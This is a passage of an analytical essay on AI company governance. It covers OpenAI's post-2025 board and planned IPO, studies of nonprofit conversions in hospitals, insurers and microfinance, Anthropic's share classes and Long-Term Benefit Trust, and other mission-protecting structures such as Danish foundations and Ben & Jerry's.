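Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His statement mentions no seat on the company's board. If he has none, his appointment meets Delaware's condition that two directors, including the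 chair of the safety committee, serve only on the nonprofit's board. California's version requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on that board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, he would not count. Insisting on that reading would be odd, since a new director with no history at the company is likely to be more independent.

On 8 June OpenAI said it had filed confidential paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission for an initial public offering. It had not settled on a date, and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Later that month, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that OpenAI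 and governments still had work to do on safety (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both reasons may be true, but the valuation report came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right does not depend on how many shares it owns. But new investors might press for a change, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive. If those rights remained, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, like SpaceX. California's agreement would still require a majority of independent directors, but it lets the company's board decide who is independent.

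Listing would also let many more shareholders sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, because the minimum stake required to sue is much lower in a listed company. Most would presumably sue when the mission had cost them money. If the safety committee delayed a profitable model, the company's charter would give the directors a strong defence, and investors would have to argue that the delay had little to do with safety.

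## What happened after nonprofit conversions in health care and microfinance

OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, so there has been little time to observe the effects, and no comparable company stayed a nonprofit to compare it with. Many more hospitals, health insurers and microfinance lenders have converted, and researchers have followed some of them for years before and after they did. Converted hospitals seem to have cut care that lost money, and converted insurers raised prices where they had a large share of the market. The evidence on whether more patients died at converted hospitals is mixed.

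### Hospitals

*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) reports that governments or private nonprofits own about four in five American hospitals. Those that convert have often been short of money for years, and some would otherwise have closed. This makes the effect of conversion hard to measure, because a decline in care may have started earlier, and an improvement may be due to the new owner's money rather than the conversion itself.

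Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, compared hospitals before and after they changed ownership. They examined 73,503 admissions of elderly Americans to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. Of these hospitals, 133 converted from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership. Patients admitted one or two years after a conversion were about nine percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients admitted to the same hospital at least five years before it, after adjusting for age, diagnosis and other characteristics. The difference disappeared from the third year after conversion.

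Death rates did not rise at hospitals that gave up for-profit status, so the disruption of changing owners probably doesn't explain the rise at hospitals that became for-profit. Those hospitals also cut staff, most deeply in the same one or two years that death rates rose, and their operating margins increased by about six percentage points. Picone and colleagues suspect that new managers saved money in ways patients and doctors could not easily see, such as reducing testing or discharge planning, and eased these cuts when the results became clear.

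The estimate is much less precise than the large sample would suggest, because only about 200 of the admissions fell in the one or two years after a conversion to for-profit ownership. Among those admissions, an increase of nine percentage points is about 18 deaths. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 2 to 17 points. A second analysis, which compared hospitals within the same area, found a rise of about 12 points, of which five remained after the third year.

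In a 2014 study, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found that mortality at hospitals that converted to for-profit status did not change significantly relative to other hospitals. They compared 237 hospitals that converted in the 2000s with others of similar size and teaching status in the same markets (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). The converting hospitals treated 1.8 million of the Medicare patients in the study (Healio, 2014). Their total margins rose by 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points at the other hospitals. Scores for giving recommended treatments improved by about six points in both groups.

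Joynt and colleagues suggest that conditions had changed since the 1990s, when the public had no Hospital Compare, a federal programme that publishes quality scores, and no strong consumer groups watching for errors. This fits Picone and colleagues' theory, since a hospital has less to gain from cuts that the public can detect. But public scores did not prevent harm everywhere. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 258 government hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018, and estimated that the changes led to about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of the period. Because the sellers were governments, not charities, the result is only indirect evidence about nonprofit conversions.

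Chance is the simpler explanation for the disagreement. Timing does not explain it, because Picone and colleagues found the extra deaths in the two years after conversion, and the 2014 study covered the same period, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. The 2014 study is better evidence about mortality, at least for recent conversions, because it included so many more patients.

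The study by Joynt and colleagues is weaker evidence about access to care. They found that the proportion of poor or minority patients did not fall at converting hospitals, but they used Medicare data, which mainly covers people over 65. They had no reliable measure of charity care and said they could not rule out a fall in it.

Herpfer and colleagues looked at that care more directly. Their data cover 5,064 hospitals that were not for-profit at the start, 509 of which converted between 1991 and 2019. Some states require the attorney general or a health agency to approve a conversion, and the rules have changed over time. Hospitals convert less often where the rules are strict. The researchers used the rules to predict conversions so that they would not mistake the effects of a hospital's financial trouble for the effects of conversion. This method works only if the laws affect hospitals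 in no other way. They found that the laws had no effect on hospital mergers unrelated to for-profit status, which supports that assumption.

Converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people with low incomes) and performed more profitable surgery. Patients were less satisfied. Some of the burden shifted to nearby nonprofit hospitals, whose emergency rooms became busier. People with business degrees replaced doctors on the boards of converted hospitals.

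The changes did not make the hospitals more profitable overall, because they now paid taxes and received less public support. Herpfer and colleagues also note that the hospitals cut services that a nonprofit hospital must provide to keep its federal tax exemption. Before converting, the hospitals may therefore have kept to their charitable mission partly because abandoning it would have meant losing the exemption.

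Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that for-profit or nonprofit status is "a distraction" if the aim is to improve hospital care. That is a fair reading of his results on quality, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a hospital can treat the patients it admits as well as before while doing less for people who cannot pay.

### Health insurers and their prices

Blue Cross and Blue Shield health plans had to be nonprofit until 1994, when their national association dropped the requirement. Many then converted to for-profit status. *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny 2019) studied conversions in 28 local markets across 11 states. Where the converting plan had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums. Medicaid enrollment also rose in these markets, perhaps because some families gave up private insurance.

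An earlier version of the research, *Does it Matter if Your Health Insurer is For-Profit?*, found no significant effect on average premiums across all the markets. The two results are compatible because a small insurer that raises its prices loses customers, whoever owns it. A dominant insurer has more freedom to raise prices, and the dominant nonprofits had apparently been charging less than they could. Ownership seems to matter most where competition is weak enough to give managers a choice.

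### How California's Blue Cross paid for its conversion

Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it to the public in early 1993 for $517 million. State law required a nonprofit health plan that converted to give charity the full value of the company over time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993), the law did not apply because Blue Cross was still a nonprofit and had kept the rest of WellPoint. A legislator's aide complained that Blue Cross "wanted the best of both worlds". OpenAI's 2019 structure was similar in that the parent remained a nonprofit while its for-profit subsidiary took money from investors.

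Over the next three years the amount going to charity grew more than thirtyfold.

| Date | What charities would receive |
|---|---|
| August 1993 | $100 million over 20 years |
| May 1994 | The same $100 million, another $25 million that year, and WellPoint shares worth $363 million |
| October 1994 | Nearly all of Blue Cross's assets, worth over $2 billion |
| September 1995 | $1 billion in cash and shares worth about $2.3 billion |
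| May 1996 | $1.04 billion in cash, plus shares, for a total of over $3.2 billion |

Blue Cross's first offer, $5 million a year for 20 years, had a present value of about $49 million at 8% interest, while its stake in WellPoint was worth $2.4 billion by May 1994. Gary Mendoza, the state official who oversaw such conversions, wrote to the directors that he did not believe any shareholder would accept a comparable return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994).

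After Blue Cross agreed to hand over nearly all its assets, the dispute shifted to their price. Consumers Union, an advocacy group, and some legislators thought an open sale might bring in more than the stock market value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Letter Fuels Rumors of Buyer Interest in Blue Cross Assets*. A 1995 offer from a competitor, Blue Shield of California, supported their view. It bid $4.8 billion for WellPoint, which valued Blue Cross's 80% stake at $3.84 billion. The directors rejected the bid and chose a merger with another insurer, Health Systems International. Mendoza approved the merger and a plan for two charities, but the merger collapsed in December. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants’ Deal Off* attributed the collapse mainly to a clash between the two chief executives over their roles and pay. The chairman of the Assembly's Judiciary Committee asked the state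 to sue, if necessary, for the full $3.3 billion.

Blue Cross returned with a new plan in February 1996, and this one went through. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *MIA Report Regarding the Conversion and Acquisition of CareFirst* (2003) sets out the terms. WellPoint paid its shareholders $10 a share, so Blue Cross received $800 million on its 80 million shares and gave it all to a new foundation, the California Endowment. A second foundation, the California HealthCare Foundation, received Blue Cross's entire stake in the merged company, which was 53.36 million shares after every three old shares became two new ones. It also received $235 million for the rest of Blue Cross's business and the Blue Cross name.

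Giving the foundation the company's shares avoided much of the argument over valuation, because the foundation would gain along with other shareholders if the company turned out to be worth more than expected. The regulator's outside consultants still had to value the name and the remaining business, which had no market price. OpenAI's charity also received shares, but a much smaller proportion of the company's total.

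The California Endowment still has more than $3 billion and funds health work in the state. But the foundations make grants, while WellPoint became an ordinary insurer and bought Blue Cross plans elsewhere. Californians were paid for the charity's assets, and its purpose of providing insurance passed to a company with different obligations.

### What other states fought over

California got its $3.2 billion through negotiation, but Connecticut, Kentucky and Ohio sued Anthem, an insurer that had acquired their Blue Cross plans. Anthem paid $113.8 million to settle, according to TaxProf Blog's *7th Circuit Denies WellPoint Deduction for $115m Paid to Settle State Lawsuits* (2010). The Connecticut plan had stopped being a nonprofit in 1984, when it became a mutual insurer, a company that belongs to its policyholders. Thirteen years later, the state argued that a charitable trust still covered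 the plan's assets. Anthem settled in 1999 by agreeing to put about $41 million into a foundation for people with little or no insurance, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The settlement left the legal argument undecided, but it suggests that a charitable trust claim can still have value years after a nonprofit changes form.

A charity's directors can weaken its bargaining position before a regulator sees the final price, as happened in Colorado. Anthem bought the local health plan for $155 million after WellPoint had offered $266 million. The plan had already signed a loan agreement with Anthem that required it to pay a $6 million fee and half the difference between the two bids if it chose another buyer. Even after paying that, it would have kept about $204 million from WellPoint's offer. WellPoint withdrew when the plan would not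 say whether it would enforce the terms. Consumer groups appealed against the approval of the sale, arguing that Anthem had once been willing to pay $160 million, but they lost.

In March 2003, Maryland's regulator refused to let CareFirst, the local Blue Cross company, become a for-profit business and sell itself to WellPoint. State law required the full value, including any premium for control, to go to a public health foundation, and barred executives from profiting personally from the deal. The regulator also examined how CareFirst had reached its decision. In 1999, three years before it applied to convert, CareFirst had sent consultants a description of its goals, which included staying dominant in its market. It did not mention the purpose stated in its main subsidiary's articles, to provide health care "at a minimum cost and expense".

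If CareFirst had stopped thinking about its purpose by 1999, its conversion would have been a result of mission drift as well as a possible cause of more. Before-and-after studies can miss the earlier drift because they use the nonprofit's behaviour before conversion as the baseline.

### Microfinance

Microfinance lenders that seek profit have a reason to make larger loans, because a $100 loan takes nearly as much work as a $1,000 loan and earns a tenth of the interest. Critics therefore watch the average loan size for signs of mission drift. It is an imperfect measure, since a poor borrower whose business grows may also want a larger loan.

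The best-known dispute in microfinance was over high interest rates and private profit. Compartamos, a Mexican lender, began as a charity in 1990 and moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of the company to the public for more than $400 million. The owners included the original charity and development organisations, but private investors, including managers, held about a third. All the proceeds went to the sellers and none to new lending. Compartamos was charging its borrowers, mostly poor women, more than 80% a year in interest. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, compared this to the moneylending that microfinance was supposed to replace. Defenders replied that profits had paid for rapid growth, from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to about 600,000 by the end of 2006. Compartamos still made small loans, so judging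 it by loan size would have missed what its critics objected to.

Mersland and Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) found little sign of the expected drift across the industry. In data on 379 lenders from 74 countries, the average loan had not grown, though lenders with higher profits or higher costs per customer tended to make larger loans. Most of these lenders had not converted, so the industry average is weak evidence about those that did. In a 2017 study of charities that became shareholder-owned lenders, D'Espallier and colleagues found that average loans grew after the change.

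### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Researchers disagreed about the effects of conversion in these sectors even though they could count deaths and premiums. Progress on OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity is harder to measure. Its managers could sincerely defend releasing a model early because people would benefit sooner, or holding it back because it might be dangerous.

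Where data exist, their reliability depends partly on who reports them. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 American agencies that changed owners between 2016 and 2019, only 60 of which became for-profit. Their quality ratings rose by almost half a star within three years, partly because of improvements the agencies reported themselves. The share of patients admitted to hospital, which is measured from insurance claims, did not change. AI companies run and publish many of their own safety tests, so better scores after a conversion would need similar caution.

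OpenAI also has no equivalent of the matched hospitals in the 2014 study. Its main competitors are few, have different owners and went through the same boom in demand after ChatGPT. If OpenAI became more commercial after 2025, it would be hard to tell whether the conversion or the competition caused the change.

Another difference is that hospitals often convert because they are failing, while investors were eager to fund OpenAI. The 2025 change might also have had less effect than a hospital's conversion, since OpenAI was already under commercial pressure and its charity still appoints the board. Herpfer and colleagues argue that competition forces nonprofit hospitals to pursue profitable work too. Similarly, an AI company facing close competition may behave much like its for-profit rivals, whatever its legal form.

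Differences in regulation, however, suggest that AI companies could drift further in pursuit of profit than converted hospitals or insurers. Drift at a converted hospital is limited because it still needs a licence and depends on public insurance programmes that inspect it and publish its scores, and a converted insurer still answers to a state insurance regulator. AI companies face far fewer such rules, and no tax rule makes an AI developer provide a specific public service the way the tax exemption makes nonprofit hospitals keep emergency rooms open. Much of the limit on OpenAI's drift therefore has to come from the promises it made to California and Delaware.

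The hospital studies are probably most useful for showing where to look for mission drift. Converted hospitals did not obviously treat their paying patients worse, but they cut back on care for people who brought in no money, and Picone and colleagues suspected that they also saved money in ways patients couldn't see. An AI company could similarly cut back on safety research and testing that customers neither pay for nor notice, even as its products kept getting better.

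## Trusts and foundations that choose the board

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was never a charity, so it did not have to make the kind of promises OpenAI made to California and Delaware. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects most of its directors, and Anthropic's seven founders control a narrow majority of the votes on most other matters. This combination is new, but other companies had already put separate bodies in charge of protecting a purpose. Danish foundations have controlled large businesses for generations, and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had a separate board for its social mission since 2000.

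### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, two of which consist of one share each, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
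| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | The founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |

The Class F share always has about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that Class A shareholders have. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains about 1.004 billion votes, and the founders keep their majority. At SpaceX, by contrast, each sale of new shares to the public slightly reduces Elon Musk's percentage.

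Anthropic's founders together owned about a tenth of the company before it listed. This estimate is implied by two figures: Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for public benefit. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do, they will together own about 2% of the company and still have at least 50.1% of the general vote. Their share of the vote would then exceed their share of the stock by about 48 percentage points, compared with 36 for Musk at SpaceX. However, Musk can choose SpaceX's whole board, while Anthropic's founders can fill only the seats that the trust does not.

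Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company received $91.6 billion from the public offering, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). It raised another $26 billion by selling Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

These companies have no votes, but some can influence Anthropic through its financing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. A safety measure that greatly reduced Anthropic's revenue could therefore also reduce its funding, even if every voting shareholder supported the measure.

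### When the founders disagree or leave

The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president and chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

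Suppose that one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes count in favour too, and the proposal passes with 60%. The Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome in a deadlock, though they include the founders. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence, because two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits let him vote the shares of two charities.

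The Class F share has no expiry date, but it ends if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, a founder can give away 98% of their Anthropic stock and keep a say in how the share is voted. If only three founders remained, any two of them could decide most shareholder votes while owning almost none of the company. The three-founder minimum is still a firmer limit than SpaceX has, because it counts only the original founders, whereas Musk's votes could pass to his heirs.

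According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of similar size after the Class F share ends, with members serving three-year terms. Public shareholders could then elect the directors whom the founders choose now, but replacing them all might take three annual meetings. The trust would still choose the majority of the board.

### Who the trustees are and whom they have chosen

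The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). They own no stock in Anthropic, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

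In late October 2026 four seats had members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this. Anthropic says trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four made their career in it. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees in 2023, did, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The lack of safety experience matters more if the trustees have to judge for themselves whether managers are playing down a technical danger than if they only have to choose good directors.

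Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, vacated the fifth seat in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason not to upset its managers, even without owning any shares, though there is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. A simple remedy would be to ban trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave the trust.

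The trust has also been slow to use its main power. By early October it had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since the technology executive Jay Kreps resigned in May, so its appointees were three of six directors, not a majority. The trust's appointees seem to have held all four seats for only a few weeks, between Narasimhan's appointment in April and Kreps's departure. Under the charter at that time, Dario Amodei could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

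### If the trust wanted to replace the chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him themselves. According to Popular AI, the registration statement bars them from day-to-day management and from setting strategy, so they would have to persuade the directors they had elected.

If those directors refused, the trust could remove them and elect others. The founders could not prevent this, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's seats. The new directors would owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so the trust could not give them orders, but it would presumably choose people who shared its concerns. Four votes out of seven would then be enough to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, though the founders' votes could keep him on the board.

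Dismissing Amodei would require the trust to have all four of its seats filled. With only three, the vote could end in a tie, and the motion would fail because it needs a majority. Amodei could not properly break a tie over his own job, but he would not need to.

The founders' best response would be to seek the employees' support. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust would prevail only if enough employees accepted its decision or stayed neutral. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they would also have votes. Rijo notes that Class E stock disappears if its holder joins a competitor, so they would do better to stay and vote.

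The trustees would therefore need to prepare much more carefully than OpenAI's directors did. They would have to give employees convincing reasons at once. It would also help to have a successor the staff respected and assurances that Anthropic's suppliers and lenders would not withdraw.

### What it takes to change or dissolve the trust

The Class F share alone does not let the founders abolish the trust. Under the charter in force in early October, turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities in several classes of shareholders. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the new structure also need substantial agreement from several parties.

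The important exception is that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust. Popular AI describes Class E as giving employees a vote on "specified protections", so requiring their agreement probably serves as a check on the founders. The check is imperfect because managers determine who has Class E shares by hiring and dismissing employees. Employees may also own ordinary stock that would lose value if the trust delayed a profitable product. But many may have joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know more than outsiders about whether a safety concern is serious.

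An earlier criticism, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The worry was that a large enough group of investors would get rid of the trust as soon as it cost them money. Class A shareholders now have less than half of the general vote and Class N holders normally have none, so investors seem much less likely to do this, and removal by insiders is now the greater risk.

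Other big changes, such as selling the company or giving up its PBC status, normally need both the board's approval and a shareholder vote. The directors the trust elects could block such a change on the board if all four seats were filled, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. Each side can therefore protect the mission from the other, unless both want to abandon it.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public benefit purpose. That would be much weaker protection than the trust, since the new holder could elect directors who interpreted the purpose very differently.

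### What Anthropic has and has not published

Until October 2026, outsiders had to piece these rules together from the company's charter and its own descriptions. On 22 October the Wall Street Journal still called the trust opaque, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. The filings answered much of the complaint, but came more than three years after Anthropic first promoted the trust.

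Anthropic blacked out parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, so outsiders cannot tell how much a delayed model would cost it. The charter in force before the listing referred to a "Voting Agreement" that covered the trust and might have restricted how it chose directors. Rijo's list of exhibits includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing with that name. Such agreements often end when a company goes public, so this one may no longer matter.

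The trust also does not have to publish its discussions or advice. The charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the public does not know whether the trustees have ever objected to such a plan. Outsiders have mostly seen them appoint people. There is therefore little evidence that the trust can stop managers from doing what they want. This does not prove that the trustees are passive, because good advice given early enough would leave no public trace.

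### The case for the structure and the case against it

Anthropic sees a weakness in the PBC form because usually only shareholders can vote the directors out. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to be accountable to someone who was not trying to make money from it, especially when its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The trustees hold no equity so that they can fill this role.

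The founders' votes are a second defence against investors. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its registration statement, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Their promise to give away most of their equity makes this claim somewhat more credible, since they would gain less from putting profit first. But even a fifth of each founder's stake was worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

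The Class F share protects Anthropic from investors, in line with the shielding hypothesis, but it does not help if the founders themselves drift, perhaps because they have convinced themselves that staying ahead of competitors is the safest course. The trust is the main protection against founder drift, yet this is also where it is weakest, because the founders can appeal to a workforce they recruited. It would be safer if the founders and employees had to wait several months before overruling the trust, so that the trustees had time to explain themselves publicly.

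The trust also lacks explicit power over the release of a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen a rule requiring managers to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Liddell and Narasimhan, both elected by the trust. They should at least hear about serious problems, but a committee that only receives information depends on managers to report what they find.

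The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The trust can elect whomever it likes to its own seats, but it seems odd to give the president a formal role in nominations when the structure relies on independent directors.

Kahn reports critics' complaint that the founders' shares and the trust leave public shareholders little say over strategy. This is true, but Anthropic disclosed it prominently, and people still bought $93.5 billion of stock. The strength of the trust matters more to people who could be harmed by an unsafe model than the weakness of Class A votes does to investors, because investors who disliked the terms could choose not to buy, while those people can't opt out of the risk.

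### How a public benefit is enforced in practice

Anthropic's listing reduced the stake that shareholders need to sue over how its directors balance profit and mission. The minimum was about $19 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and it is now $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach that minimum, so a campaign group with a few wealthy supporters could qualify.

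The trust probably could not bring this kind of suit alone, because it has only one share with no economic value and its trustees own no stock. It could replace its directors if they neglected the mission. The general public cannot enforce the trustees' own duties. The original trust agreement gave that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had held large enough stakes for long enough.

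Even a shareholder with enough stock to sue would have a difficult case because of the safe harbour that protected MPower's directors. An AI company's board could usually find a respectable reason for releasing a model, such as its medical uses or the danger of leaving the field to less careful competitors. The law can more easily make directors consider a public benefit than make them give it any particular weight.

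Publicity may therefore do more than the courts to prevent mission drift. Anthropic has promised to publish an annual report on its public benefit, which is more than Delaware requires. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses its progress under five headings, beginning with technical AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", but Anthropic chose the measures of success and wrote the assessment itself. The trust's commentary would be more useful if it regularly named decisions that the trustees had questioned and explained what happened next.

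### Danish companies with foundation owners

Denmark has far more experience with foundations that control businesses. Charitable or family foundations control several of its largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has no owners. Its charter sets its purpose, and a public authority supervises its board.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. In an earlier study, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed companies with foundation owners performed no worse financially than other companies, even though nobody who controlled them stood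 to get rich from their success.

These results weaken the objection that a company needs owners with money at stake to run well. They do not show that foundation ownership makes companies last longer, because founders may be more likely to create foundations for businesses that are already strong. Some charters also require the foundation to keep control, which partly explains the stable ownership. The studies are better evidence about patience than about mission drift, since a brewer can survive for a century without much of a public mission.

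A Danish foundation usually also owns a large part of its company, which gives it income, expertise and a reason to pay attention. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77% of the votes, through a holding company. It used those votes in 2025, after competition in weight-loss drugs had sharply reduced the company's share price. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, while the board preferred gradual change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The following month, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, as the new chair.

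The foundation succeeded where OpenAI's nonprofit board had failed in 2023, partly because it was not trying to remove a popular chief executive and Novo Nordisk's staff could not simply take the company's factories and patents to a competitor. It also helped that the foundation was acting to improve commercial performance, so its interests broadly matched those of other investors, even if some disliked its methods. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, is most likely to be needed when the company is doing very well and the trustees want it to slow down. Novo Nordisk's experience therefore shows that a foundation can replace a board, but not that it would do so if this badly hurt its own interests.

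### Ben & Jerry's and its mission board

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000. To win the founders' support, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. Most of the board's members chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. Both sides therefore had a reasonable claim to decide any question that involved both ethics and sales.

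That question arose in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream in both Israel and the occupied territory.

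The mission board sued to stop the sale. In August 2022 Andrew Carter, a federal judge in Manhattan, refused to block it while the case continued, because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by preventing it from speaking out in support of Palestinians. It later also alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism and without the consultation their agreement required. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

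Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune that the mission directors could do "whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. He has a point about incentives, because the directors bore none of the cost of the boycott. The sale they provoked also left them with less influence over where the ice cream was sold. But their position was less secure than he suggests. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as a new company, Magnum, which introduced a nine-year term limit for the mission board. The limit made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other members ineligible to stay.

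The mission board's main difficulty was that it did not control the people who had to carry out the policies it announced. Its best remedy was a lawsuit, which was too slow to stop a sale. Anthropic's trust is better placed because it can elect most of the directors who supervise the chief executive without going to court.

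## How Musk v. OpenAI tested who can sue over a mission

Ben & Jerry's mission board could sue Unilever because it had a contract, but most people who think a charity has abandoned its purpose have no such contract. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 as a donor and co-founder, and the court let his case go to trial. In May 2026 it dismissed his claims because he had brought them too late.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

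State attorneys general normally enforce a charity's purpose because the people it serves may be too numerous and loosely defined to bring a case themselves. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend its donations fighting lawsuits from people who disliked its decisions. But an attorney general has many other duties and may lack the staff, evidence or political will to act.

Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians*, the state's Supreme Court extended that right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the trust. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the *Holt* court wanted to supplement the attorney general's efforts without exposing charities to harassing lawsuits from the general public.

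Musk did not qualify to sue as a director. *Turner v. Victoria* protects directors who lose their seats after suing, but Musk had left OpenAI's board six years before he sued. He also applied to sue on the attorney general's behalf, but the application failed, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). His donations were his only remaining basis for suing.

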